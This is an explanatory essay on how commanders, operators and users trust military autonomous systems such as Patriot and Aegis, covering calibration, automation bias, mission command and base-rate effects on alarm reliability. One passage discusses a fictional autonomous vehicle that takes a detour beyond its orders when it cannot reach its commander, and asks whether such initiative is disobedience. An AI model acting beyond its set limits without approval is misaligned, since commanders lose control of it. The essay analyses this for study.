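# Trust requirements of commanders, operators and users of autonomous systems

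## The people around an autonomous system, and what trust means

Trust in an autonomous system is a person's willingness to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain and matters. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among actions or recommendations without step-by-step human instruction. Engineers were writing about people's trust in automatic controls by the 1970s, and much of the research since has concerned autopilots, plant controllers and alarms. Armed forces have long dealt with this issue too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists several weapons, some of them decades old, that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. They include the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, which defend against aircraft and missiles.

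### Four roles

One example is an air-defense battery with friendly aircraft overhead. A typical Patriot battery includes a radar, an engagement control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software labels each object on the radar as friendly, unknown or hostile, and depending on the settings it can recommend an attack or begin one.

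The commander authorizes the battery's use on a mission, sets its limits and answers for the result. The operator works at the console, supervises the system while it runs, and can accept, correct or stop what it does. A friendly pilot passing overhead is a user, who depends on the battery to recognize the aircraft but has no say in how it runs. The developer designed, built and tested the system, perhaps years before any of the others saw it.

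The pilot has a lot at stake. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

One person may hold two roles. A sergeant who decides to launch a small drone and then monitors its flight is both commander and operator, and a driver with automated steering both supervises the system and depends on it. Writers also use the terms differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write "user" for the soldier or sailor at an air-defense console, who is an operator in the sense above. Keeping the roles apart is useful because people in them may not trust in the same way. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, report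 an observation from transportation research that an engineer's trust differs from an operator's or a passenger's.

### In motion and at rest, in the loop and on the loop

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, applies the term "autonomy" to software as well as to the missiles and vehicles most people picture. Autonomy "in motion" has a physical presence, as in robots and self-driving vehicles. Autonomy "at rest" operates in software, and includes programs that plan or give expert advice. Amazon, one of the board's examples, uses both kinds, with software that recommends products and robots that work in its warehouses.

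A program that ranks targets for an officer is therefore an autonomous system, even though it doesn't move or fire anything. It can also fail in ways that are hard to see from any single recommendation. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis of military AI risk, gives the example of a program that learns during training to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Every target on its list might be genuine, but the list could still be a poor guide to which targets matter most.

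The board also distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules and permit no deviation, from autonomous systems, which compose and select their own courses of action. The board concedes that no machine or person is truly autonomous, but the distinction matters when judging the evidence. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military human-machine teams, found much less research on trust in autonomous systems and AI than on trust in automation. Findings about autopilots may well apply to software that learns, but researchers need to show that they do.

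The system's settings determine how much the operator does. With a human "in the loop," the system can't attack until a person chooses or approves the target. With a human "on the loop," the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Kahn and colleagues describe both arrangements in Patriot and Aegis. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and prioritizes threats, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless the operator halts it. Hesitation by the operator therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

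Other weapons, once active, select and engage targets without human intervention. Nobody supervises the individual attack, so any trust the weapon requires must exist before the commander sends it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people do not distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is something a person has in a system, and the system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that trust for a given task in given conditions. Reliance is what the person does with the system, whether they accept its output, check it, override it or switch the system off.

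Researchers don't agree on what kind of mental state trust is. Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Another widely used definition is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Wisniewski et al. connect the two using the example of a car's navigation system. The attitude is the driver's belief that the system will probably get the car there on time, and the willingness to follow its route comes from that belief. Under either definition, trust comes before reliance but doesn't guarantee it.

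The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that was no longer trustworthy. The system had malfunctioned, but the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast this with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it when other factors affect their behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study of a navigation aid, errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of finding their own way. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Israelsen and Ahmed discuss, feedback on a system's performance tended to raise the trust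 that people reported, but their behavior did not match. Questionnaire scores may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use a system.

The USS *Vincennes* incident in 1988 illustrates the third gap, between trustworthiness and reliance. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of bias against automation. The facts they give fit at least as well with the crew misreading the display under extreme stress, which would not necessarily mean they distrusted it.

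### What trust rests on

Lee and See say that trust is based on information about a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present job.

For the operator in the control station, performance might be the share of yesterday's labels that proved correct. Process would include how a label depends on an object's speed, location and reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Purpose would include the threats the designers had in mind. An operator's trust tends to be fragile if it rests on only one of these, such as the performance record. An operator who also understands the process can foresee that a good record won't last if a friendly aircraft's transponder fails.

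This helps explain an odd result in the experiments that Lee and See review. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People could work around an error they understood, so they kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance.

Trust may match a system's real capability or miss it. Calibration is the correspondence between the two, so that trust above the system's capability is overtrust and trust below it is undertrust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes one level of capability from another. Suppose that the battery's software labels 90 of every 100 objects correctly in clear conditions and 60 of every 100 under jamming, and that each condition holds half the time. Three operators might expect the following:

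| Operator's expectation | Clear | Jamming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 75 | 75 | Right on average, with no resolution |
| Too wary, but alert to conditions | 70 | 40 | Undertrust, with good resolution |
| Matches the software | 90 | 60 | Good calibration and good resolution |

The operator who always expects 75 is exactly right on average but overtrusts the software under jamming, when overtrust does the most harm. The wary operator makes needless checks but knows when to check hardest. Resolution can be finer still, with trust in each label high when the software is right and low when it is wrong.

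Lee and See add another property, specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. People can be quite specific in their trust. In the studies Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Two people with the same information may still trust a system differently. In a 2015 review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust automation. Konaev and colleagues connect it with age, personality and culture, and note that age differences could matter in a military where commanders tend to be older. Situational trust varies with the task and its context. Pak et al. drew on this layer in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (2017) to study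 whether people trust automation more in some fields than in others. Learned trust comes from experience. A new operator relies mostly on disposition, which matters less as they gain experience with the system.

People who are inclined to trust are not necessarily gullible. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how the automation performs.

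### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley gave the resulting errors their usual names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms often cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is.

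Real attacks were so rare in Iraq that even a radar with a low error rate could have produced mostly false alarms. If all 41,000 sorties had passed a single radar whose software mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a threat, and it had also detected all nine real attacks, 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false. An operator would have had good reason to doubt them. A less sensitive setting would produce fewer false alarms but risk missing a missile.

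Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers automate a function and managers introduce it without due regard for the effect on human performance. Israelsen and Ahmed use the term for the choice to deploy a system in an unsuitable context. In the battery, the commander makes that choice, so an operator's misuse may begin with someone else's decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong instruction (an error of commission) or fail to act because it raised no alert (an error of omission), despite contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study of an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, yet 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional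 checklist. Without that contrary evidence, following the advice would still have been an error, but not automation bias.

Researchers dispute whether the bias is really a matter of trust. It may arise because people trust the machine too much, or because they use its output as a shortcut to save mental effort, whatever they think of its authority. One experiment gives the shortcut explanation some support, having found only a weak link between believing in computers' superior judgment and making errors of commission. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both explanations by distinguishing a "weak" form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a "strong" form, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. The two forms call for different remedies. A warning that the software is fallible might help an operator who defers to it, but would do little for one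 who has no attention to spare for a second display.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

People also trust systems too little. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that some people reject a program's advice after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. A campaign to raise trust may help them but worsen overtrust in everyone else. The Defense Science Board, which wanted the US military to adopt autonomy faster, warned that both overtrust and undertrust would lead to misapplication. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

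If the operator accepts every label, the battery is right exactly as often as its software. The operator improves on the software only by rejecting more wrong labels than right ones, which requires trust with enough resolution to tell them apart. Lee and See report that a person and a machine together can outperform either alone when the person's trust is appropriate.

Calibrated trust doesn't require checking everything. Relying on an imperfect system can be the right choice even though it will sometimes lead to a bad outcome, and some researchers would give automation the final authority when there is no time for a person to act. Calibrated trust also isn't enough to determine what to do. An operator who correctly believes that a "hostile" label is right nine times in ten still has to weigh the possible loss of a friendly aircrew against the possible loss of whatever the battery is defending.

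Complex algorithms may perform well but be very hard to understand, which can make it difficult for people to calibrate their trust. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes be the wiser choice, because the people who depend on it would know when to trust it. They leave open how often better calibration is worth the loss in capability.

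## What commanders, operators and users each need to trust

In June 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, told a department symposium that bringing AI into the armed forces was "about trust." She said that operators need to trust what AI systems produce, while commanders need to trust "the legal, ethical and moral foundations of explainable AI." Americans in general, she added, need to trust the values that the department builds into each application. The US Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* summarizes the speech.

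Hicks's list, which was meant as policy rather than theory, leaves out users, such as the pilot who flies over an air-defense battery. Commanders also need to know how often the machine will be wrong, even when they are satisfied that its use is lawful, but the list suggests that they can leave concerns about its outputs to their operators.

Razin and Alexander, who work on testing military systems, argue in *Developing AI Trust* (2024) that both the trustworthiness a system needs and the evidence for it depend on who is trusting it. An operator needs to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work, but has less need to know how it works. Some testers need to see much more of the algorithm. Members of the public may care most about whether the software is fair, which might not be an operator's priority during a mission.

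In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) add political leaders to the list. They also divide trust into five "trust points": the purpose for which people use the AI, the data that goes in, how the system processes it, the output, and the organization around it. They call these points multiplicative, so that no trust in one means no trust overall. They give no numbers, but if someone's trust at each point were 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product would be only 0.59.

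This helps explain why a headquarters that distrusts the data might ignore a good algorithm. But strict multiplication is too pessimistic where people can check the data, because an officer who distrusts one feed can still use it as a reason to look at another. A high product also doesn't mean the system deserves the trust.

### The commander

The commander decides whether to use the system on a given mission, and within what limits of place, time and target. That requires knowing the system's operating envelope (the conditions its developers designed and tested it for) and whether the mission falls inside it. A good general reputation isn't enough. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a highly lethal attack drone that a regular army unit finds trustworthy but a peacekeeping force does not, because the peacekeepers' mission gives them little use for it.

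Commanders also have to think about total harm over many uses. If a battery's software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a threat, an operator who sees 50 friendly aircraft in a shift has about a 0.5% chance of seeing this error that day, and could reasonably regard the software as excellent. Over the 41,000 sorties in the Iraq example, the same rate would produce about four errors, and the commander has to judge whether the crews would catch them all.

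For that reason, the commander also needs to trust that the crew is competent and that the system will follow orders and the law. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood separates performance trust, that something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, that it is sincere and ethical. Wood describes targeting software that finds enemy vehicles reliably but never takes nearby civilians into account. Software that did not strike when civilians were close might score worse in a test that counted only destroyed vehicles.

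The evidence for this comes from test reports, exercises and the accounts of crews who have used the system. Commanders usually have hours or days to consider it, but they learn slowly from their decisions. Balis and O'Neill contrast them with financial traders, who get frequent confirmation of whether an algorithm works. The result of a decision in war may appear much later, and other causes will have affected it. Some commanders also ask for new intelligence when the first report contradicts what they already believed.

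Once the system is on its way, the commander may not be able to recall it. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks points out that an enemy will try very hard to press any off switch a weapon has. He therefore wants a person to make a go/no-go decision before the mission starts, knowing that recall may be impossible. If it is, limits on where and how long the system can operate have to replace the recall order.

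Too much trust at this level repeats one error across many uses. It could also repeat the error across many machines at once, because networked systems can spread a single fault through a whole force, as Wood notes. Too little trust wastes the system or leaves people to do dangerous work in its place. In a civilian example from Balis and O'Neill, NASA worried so much about failure that it made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomy and had large teams of engineers micromanage them.

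### The operator

An operator has to judge one output at a time. Even if the operator knows that the software is right nine times in ten, they can't tell from that rate whether a particular output is correct. Run-time indicators are meant to help by showing how far to trust the system at a given moment. Balis and O'Neill describe software that monitors itself and alerts the operator when incoming data starts to shift or the system begins to behave in ways nobody has seen before.

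*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a Norwegian study of AI in military operations, discusses a proposal for systems that estimate their own uncertainty about their knowledge, condition and reasoning. Mayer cautions that the estimate may have the same weaknesses as the reasoning it describes, and that people who have to act quickly may not look at it. Some operators can check the machine against another sensor, while others depend entirely on what it shows them.

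Air defense operators may have only seconds to act. An override button is little use to someone who can't work out what is happening before the missile launches, or who expects to suffer for using it. If operators face an inquiry for stopping a correct engagement but can blame the software for letting a wrong one proceed, they will learn to let engagements proceed. Training can have a similar effect. Razin and Alexander write that Patriot crews in 2003 had the time and the means to stop two fatal engagements of friendly aircraft, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it.

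In a study Mayer reports, pilots who received computer advice on de-icing did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. An operator who trusts individual outputs too much passes on the machine's errors. One who trusts them too little may stop a valid defense, or spend so much effort rechecking routine outputs that none is left for the doubtful ones.

### The user

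Users often decide only whether to come near the system or depend on it at all. The pilot crossing a defended area needs to know when and where the battery is active, needs it to behave predictably toward aircraft on agreed routes, and above all needs it not to mistake the aircraft for a target. The pilot has little practical need to know how the software tells a jet from a missile.

The pilot has almost no direct evidence about any of this, only published routes and procedures, a transponder that seemed to work before takeoff, and what other pilots say. The pilot may have plenty of time to consider these beforehand, but has almost none once the battery has fired, and can't switch it off. Much of the pilot's trust is therefore in the operator to question a strange label and in the commander to have made sure the battery had information about the flight.

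Balis and O'Neill give an example of how this kind of trust can work. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute, which helped restore confidence. The machine involved no AI, but the paratroopers were users in this sense. One safe jump provides very little evidence about a fault that occurs once in 10,000, but it shows that the supervisor is willing to share the risk, and the random choice prevents the supervisor from picking a good parachute.

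Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, in which people trust a machine because they trust someone who knows it. They expect it to weaken as AI spreads and fewer people know the designers. It is also risky for users because the person vouching for the system may be wrong. A pilot who trusts the system too much might fly through the area without confirming that the battery has the flight plan, while one who trusts it too little might take a longer route or refuse a mission that troops on the ground need.

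| | Commander | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send the system, and within what limits | Whether to accept, check or stop this output | Whether to enter its reach or depend on it |
| What they must be able to trust | Operating envelope, total harm over many uses, obedience to orders and law, the crew, recall | This output now, run-time indicators, an override that works and carries no penalty | Predictable behavior, warning, not being mistaken for a target, the operator and commander |
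| Evidence | Tests, exercises, crews' accounts | Displays, other sensors, experience with the system | Published procedures, reputation, the word of people in charge |
| Time | Usually hours or days, sometimes minutes | Often seconds | Often ample beforehand, almost none once the system acts |
| Recourse | Tighter limits, cancellation, recall where possible | Checking, overriding, switching off | Staying away, identifying oneself, contacting the operator |
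| Harm from too much trust | One error repeated across many uses | A wrong output takes effect | Exposure to a danger the user can't stop |
| Harm from too little trust | A useful system stays idle, or people take its risks | Missed threats and needless work | Detours and refused missions |

Commanders increasingly read system outputs themselves, although the commander's column leaves that to someone else. Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and support for command decisions, and argues that misplaced trust becomes more dangerous in that order. The uses also build on one another, since a recommended plan may depend on autonomous vehicles performing as expected, and the vehicles depend on software that interprets their sensors. A commander who uses a program that recommends plans has to judge its output, as an operator does, and may be several steps away from the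 data that would reveal a mistake.

### Is predictability enough?

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks base an argument on the difference between how soldiers trust a rifle and how they trust a comrade. Thin trust means knowing what something will do, and a record of reliability in familiar conditions can support it. Thick trust means knowing why, so that a soldier can expect sensible behavior even in a new situation. Thin trust is enough for equipment, but soldiers need thick trust in each other because battlefields change quickly and training can't cover every case.

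Roff and Danks consider a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, responds to changes in context and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. They think such weapons will probably exist in the near future. Because the weapon adapts, soldiers will struggle to predict what it will do, which undermines thin trust. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, since it has no human beliefs or desires and human ideas about reasons may not apply to it. This undermines thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that, for such weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

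In the interview with Increment, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will consider hostile. The person giving the order may not care about the route, but will care a great deal whether the robot treats a surrendering soldier as hostile. A system can stay predictably within its limits even if its methods are unpredictable. Thin trust in those limits may be enough for many purposes, and the pilot overhead needs only to predict that the battery won't fire on friendly aircraft.

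But some limits depend on understanding the situation. Danks says AI developers have been good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, and less good at building ones that recognize which context they are in. A robot can stay inside a boundary on a map as long as its navigation works, but to spare people who surrender, it must recognize surrender, including forms its developers never tested. Roff and Danks's argument is much stronger for limits that depend on this kind of understanding.

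Wood disputes the claim that deeper trust requires knowing why a system acts as it does. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, who knows more about why animals behave as they do. Handlers of military dogs develop a feel for when a dog may misbehave. Wood thinks people could likewise come to trust opaque AI through familiarity, and that thorough testing could show such a system to be capable, reliable and even, in a loose sense, ethical.

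These examples show that people trust what they don't understand, but not that the trust is deserved. The pet owner may be overtrusting the dog. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not make an animal predictable, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Comrades are also less opaque than they seem, because a soldier can ask another soldier for their reasons and can often guess them by imagining being in the same position.

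One response would be to have the system explain its decisions. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, calls transparency crucial to interpersonal trust because it helps operators understand how a weapon reaches its decisions. Razin and Alexander are more skeptical. In the research they review, many people don't examine explanations critically, and the mere appearance of transparency can reassure them. Explanations can also confuse operators or add to their workload. They might make deeper trust possible for someone with the time and knowledge to test them, but an operator in the middle of an engagement seldom has both.

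Roff and Danks suggest three measures: a specialist handler for each system, training with the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone understands them and their uses. They think soldiers may need all three. According to Mayer, they also warn that trust formed in low-risk basic training may differ from trust formed in exercises that simulate battle.

In Wood's account, handlers would take part while developers were still training the AI, trying to trick or break it, and would later go with it into the field and help with repairs. This would give operators direct knowledge of how the system fails, which a good performance record can't provide. But the comparison with dogs has limits. Mayer notes that a few keystrokes could retrain a swarm of drones, and a handler's instincts might then no longer match the swarm's behavior. Handlers can also become attached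 to a system they know well. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

### Trust or mere reliance?

Some critics say that this misuses the word "trust." On the traditional view, trusting someone involves believing in their goodwill as well as their competence, which is why people can feel betrayed. A machine has no goodwill, so people can only rely on it. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can design it for accountability and others can hold people responsible when it fails.

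Balis and O'Neill reply by defining trust in AI as positive expectations of its behavior, whatever its intentions or lack of them. This definition fits everyday usage. It also keeps trust distinct from reliance, since an operator who uses a system only on an officer's orders may trust it very little.

The critics are right that moral trust belongs mainly with people. Razin and Alexander divide trust into expectations about capability, integrity and benevolence. A pilot can expect capability from a battery, but should look for benevolence towards friendly aircraft in its designers, crew and commander. Bryson's emphasis on accountability helps because it keeps attention on those people, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. The commander has to decide whether to depend on the machine before any inquiry can assign responsibility.

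### Mission command and meaningful human command

McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that states discussing how to regulate autonomous weapons have concentrated on human control and hardly mention trust in the system. Many have used the phrase "meaningful human control," which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) define in *Meaningful Human Command* as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. The operator needs training, clear information and enough time to act, and the system needs thorough testing and a framework that makes people accountable for it.

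Hepworth and colleagues think this standard is a poor fit for war. An enemy can jam the link that constant supervision depends on, and waiting for a person's approval gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a scheme in which people set out in advance what a system may do, much as patients leave directives about future medical care, but Hepworth and colleagues base it on the military practice of mission command.

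Mission command goes back to the Prussian Army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. If the situation changes and they can't reach the commander, they are expected to use their initiative within the commander's intent. This depends on mutual trust, because commanders have to believe that their subordinates are competent and subordinates have to trust the commander enough to take risks.

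Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 proposal would treat a machine as the subordinate. They illustrate it with a fictional story about an unconscious soldier who needs surgery. Aircraft can't reach the unit, so the commander orders an autonomous ground vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

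On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so it informs the commander and continues. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle is in a dead zone, so the message it sends doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

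Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as mission command working as it should. It is also where the commander's trust matters most. The vehicle had orders about when to report, but none about what to do if it couldn't. It had to rank the soldier's survival, the need for concealment and the commander's time limit, and it received approval only after it had acted. If the detour had led toward enemy troops, the same initiative would have looked like disobedience. A real commander would want to know in advance how the vehicle behaves without a link, and which instruction it would set aside first.

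The commander would also need to be confident that the vehicle had interpreted the order correctly. In the story, the vehicle confirms the route and the main constraints, as a human subordinate would. But repeating an order is weak evidence of understanding it, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that shared understanding between people and machines is still an open research problem. Existing studies measure only the human side of this understanding.

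The soldier on the vehicle is a user with no decision to make. The commander has to judge, on the soldier's behalf, everything the soldier would need to trust, and also has to judge the safety of the rest of the unit. The route was chosen with the unit's safety in mind, since the fastest one might have exposed the others to fire.

In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker thought that only some principles of mission command clearly applied to machines. Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about commander's intent, mission orders, shared understanding and initiative, though they qualify the last two. Their revised ratings depend heavily on the story, in which they decided how well the vehicle would perform. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply. The commander can develop "functional confidence" in the machine within set limits, but the machine can't trust the commander in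 return.

Hepworth and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with Roff and Danks's argument. Hepworth and colleagues list greater autonomy as a requirement, because a machine that can perform only a few actions can't interpret a commander's intent. Roff and Danks's argument implies that the same autonomy makes the machine harder to trust. The two positions are compatible only if commanders can learn how a system sets its priorities well enough to anticipate what it will do when the plan fails, which testing the vehicle in familiar conditions wouldn't establish.

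A human handler could preserve some of the mutual trust that a commander can't have with a machine. Under Wood's scheme, officers would give orders to handlers, who would have to judge on the spot whether using the system was lawful and halt the strike if it wasn't. The commander would need to trust the handler's knowledge of the machine, and the handler would need to trust the commander to support a refusal.

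## Why a developer's trust does not carry over to deployment

Commanders and operators usually receive a new system along with its developer's test results. In 2016 the Defense Science Board argued that such results are essential but not enough to decide whether to trust the system. Developers have to establish trustworthiness at design time, but it will inevitably vary with the circumstances once the system is in use. People therefore also need ways to tell at run time whether the system is still working reliably and within its operating envelope, and to act if it isn't.

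A developer's trust in a system can be well founded and still depend on conditions that nobody else has agreed to. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarizes research on aerospace automation in which engineers expected people to use a system as its designers intended, operators expected it to perform acceptably, and managers expected it to meet the needs of the mission. In war these expectations soon conflict. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board noted with admiration that deployed troops often used unmanned systems in ways their engineers had not anticipated. It also noted that most experience with these systems came from places where the United States had unchallenged control of the air. A good record there is weak evidence of how a system will perform under jamming or attack.

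Engineers and operators can disagree even about the same flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of data from a two-seat airplane that could fly itself. On the ground, its software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. The engineers saw the system performing as it should, but the test pilot could find it unsatisfactory and sometimes taxied by hand. Better test data wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because the pilot wanted something the engineers hadn't designed for. The trust the crew needed was lowest during taxiing and highest during landing. Only three engineers and two pilots took part, and they rated their trust afterward from recordings, so the study can't show how common such disagreements are.

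### Six barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board listed six barriers that can undermine a carefully designed system once it has to work with people. One is that machines sense and reason differently from their human teammates. An air-defense battery's software might classify an aircraft by its speed and its failure to answer an electronic query, while the operator has heard over the radio that a damaged friendly jet is coming home. The software and the operator would then be working from different assumptions about the same aircraft.

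A machine may also lack awareness of itself and its surroundings. Designers can easily build a system that monitors its battery level, but it's much harder to build one that detects when it is operating outside the conditions they assumed, or when someone is feeding it false GPS signals. A Defense One report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental program that recognized targets well under perfect conditions but failed badly after a subtle change. According to Military Times, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, the Air Force general who disclosed the case in 2021. A run-time indicator based on that confidence score would have reassured operators when they needed a warning.

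The third barrier consists of four shortcomings. People may be unable to see what the system is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability), correct or stop it in time (directability), or reconstruct its reasons afterward from a reliable record (auditability). A developer in a laboratory can often pause the software, read its logs and run the same case again. An operator with an aircraft approaching can't do any of that, so may have much less reason to trust the same software.

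An operator and an autonomous system can also work toward different goals. The board says this happened in many of the automation-related airline accidents of the 1990s. A crew might be trying to stay on the approach path to the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). Both could be working exactly as trained or programmed.

Poor interfaces make these problems worse, since using a mouse may be too slow in an emergency. The last barrier is learning, because a system that changes with experience will eventually behave in ways that the tests it passed before fielding did not cover.

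Most of these barriers arise from interactions between the machine and the people around it, so a developer who tests only the machine may never encounter them. Even without these barriers, a developer's test results can mislead the people who receive them.

### The same software in the test and in the field

Imagine software that identifies hostile tracks for an air-defense battery. It flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones. The developer has measured both figures correctly, using a test in which half the tracks were hostile. In the field, only 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. For 10,000 tracks in each setting, the expected results are:

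| | Test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 5,000 | 10 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 4,750 (95%) | 9.5 (95%) |
| Friendly tracks | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Friendly tracks flagged | 50 (1%) | 99.9 (1%) |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 8.7% |
| Share of all tracks labeled correctly | 97% | 99% |

The developer's two figures still hold in the field. Alarms are far less reliable there only because hostile tracks are much rarer than in the test, just as real attacks were rare in Iraq.

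*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap and gives the general formula, which comes from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), *s* the share of hostile tracks that the software flags, and *q* the share of friendly tracks that it flags. Then

P(hostile, given an alarm) = *s*π / [*s*π + *q*(1 − π)]

With *s* = 0.95, *q* = 0.01 and π = 0.001, the result is 0.087. The same problem arises with detectors other than radar. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the example of a detector of AI-written essays whose positive results are right 16% of the time in one population and 95% in another.

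Some popular measures of performance conceal the problem. The identifier's overall accuracy is higher in the field than in the test, although software that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates generally makes no sense. Another common measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that software gives a randomly chosen hostile track a higher score than a randomly chosen friendly one. In simulations reported in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), ROC-AUC did not change with the base rate, so a developer who used it would have the same excellent number for the test and the field.

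#### What the figures mean for each role

The commander has to plan for about 100 false alarms and 9.5 true ones in every 10,000 field tracks. Even if the crews dismissed 99% of the false alarms, they would fire on about one friendly aircraft. The commander can compare that loss with the harm the battery is likely to prevent, or reduce the loss by limiting when crews may fire.

The operator has to decide about one alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged track is hostile, *Cf* the cost of firing on a friendly aircraft, and *Cm* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to fire on a hostile one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the operator fires, the track is friendly with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Cf*. If the operator holds fire, the expected cost is *pCm*. Firing is the better choice when

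(1 − *p*)*Cf* < *pCm*

Adding *pCf* to both sides gives *Cf* < *p*(*Cf* + *Cm*), and therefore

*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*)

If a wrongful shot is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. An alarm is well above that threshold in the developer's test but far below it in the field, where the operator should hold fire unless other evidence raises the probability. A second check that was equally accurate and made independent errors would raise the probability to 90%, but one that depended on the same broken transponder might add almost nothing.

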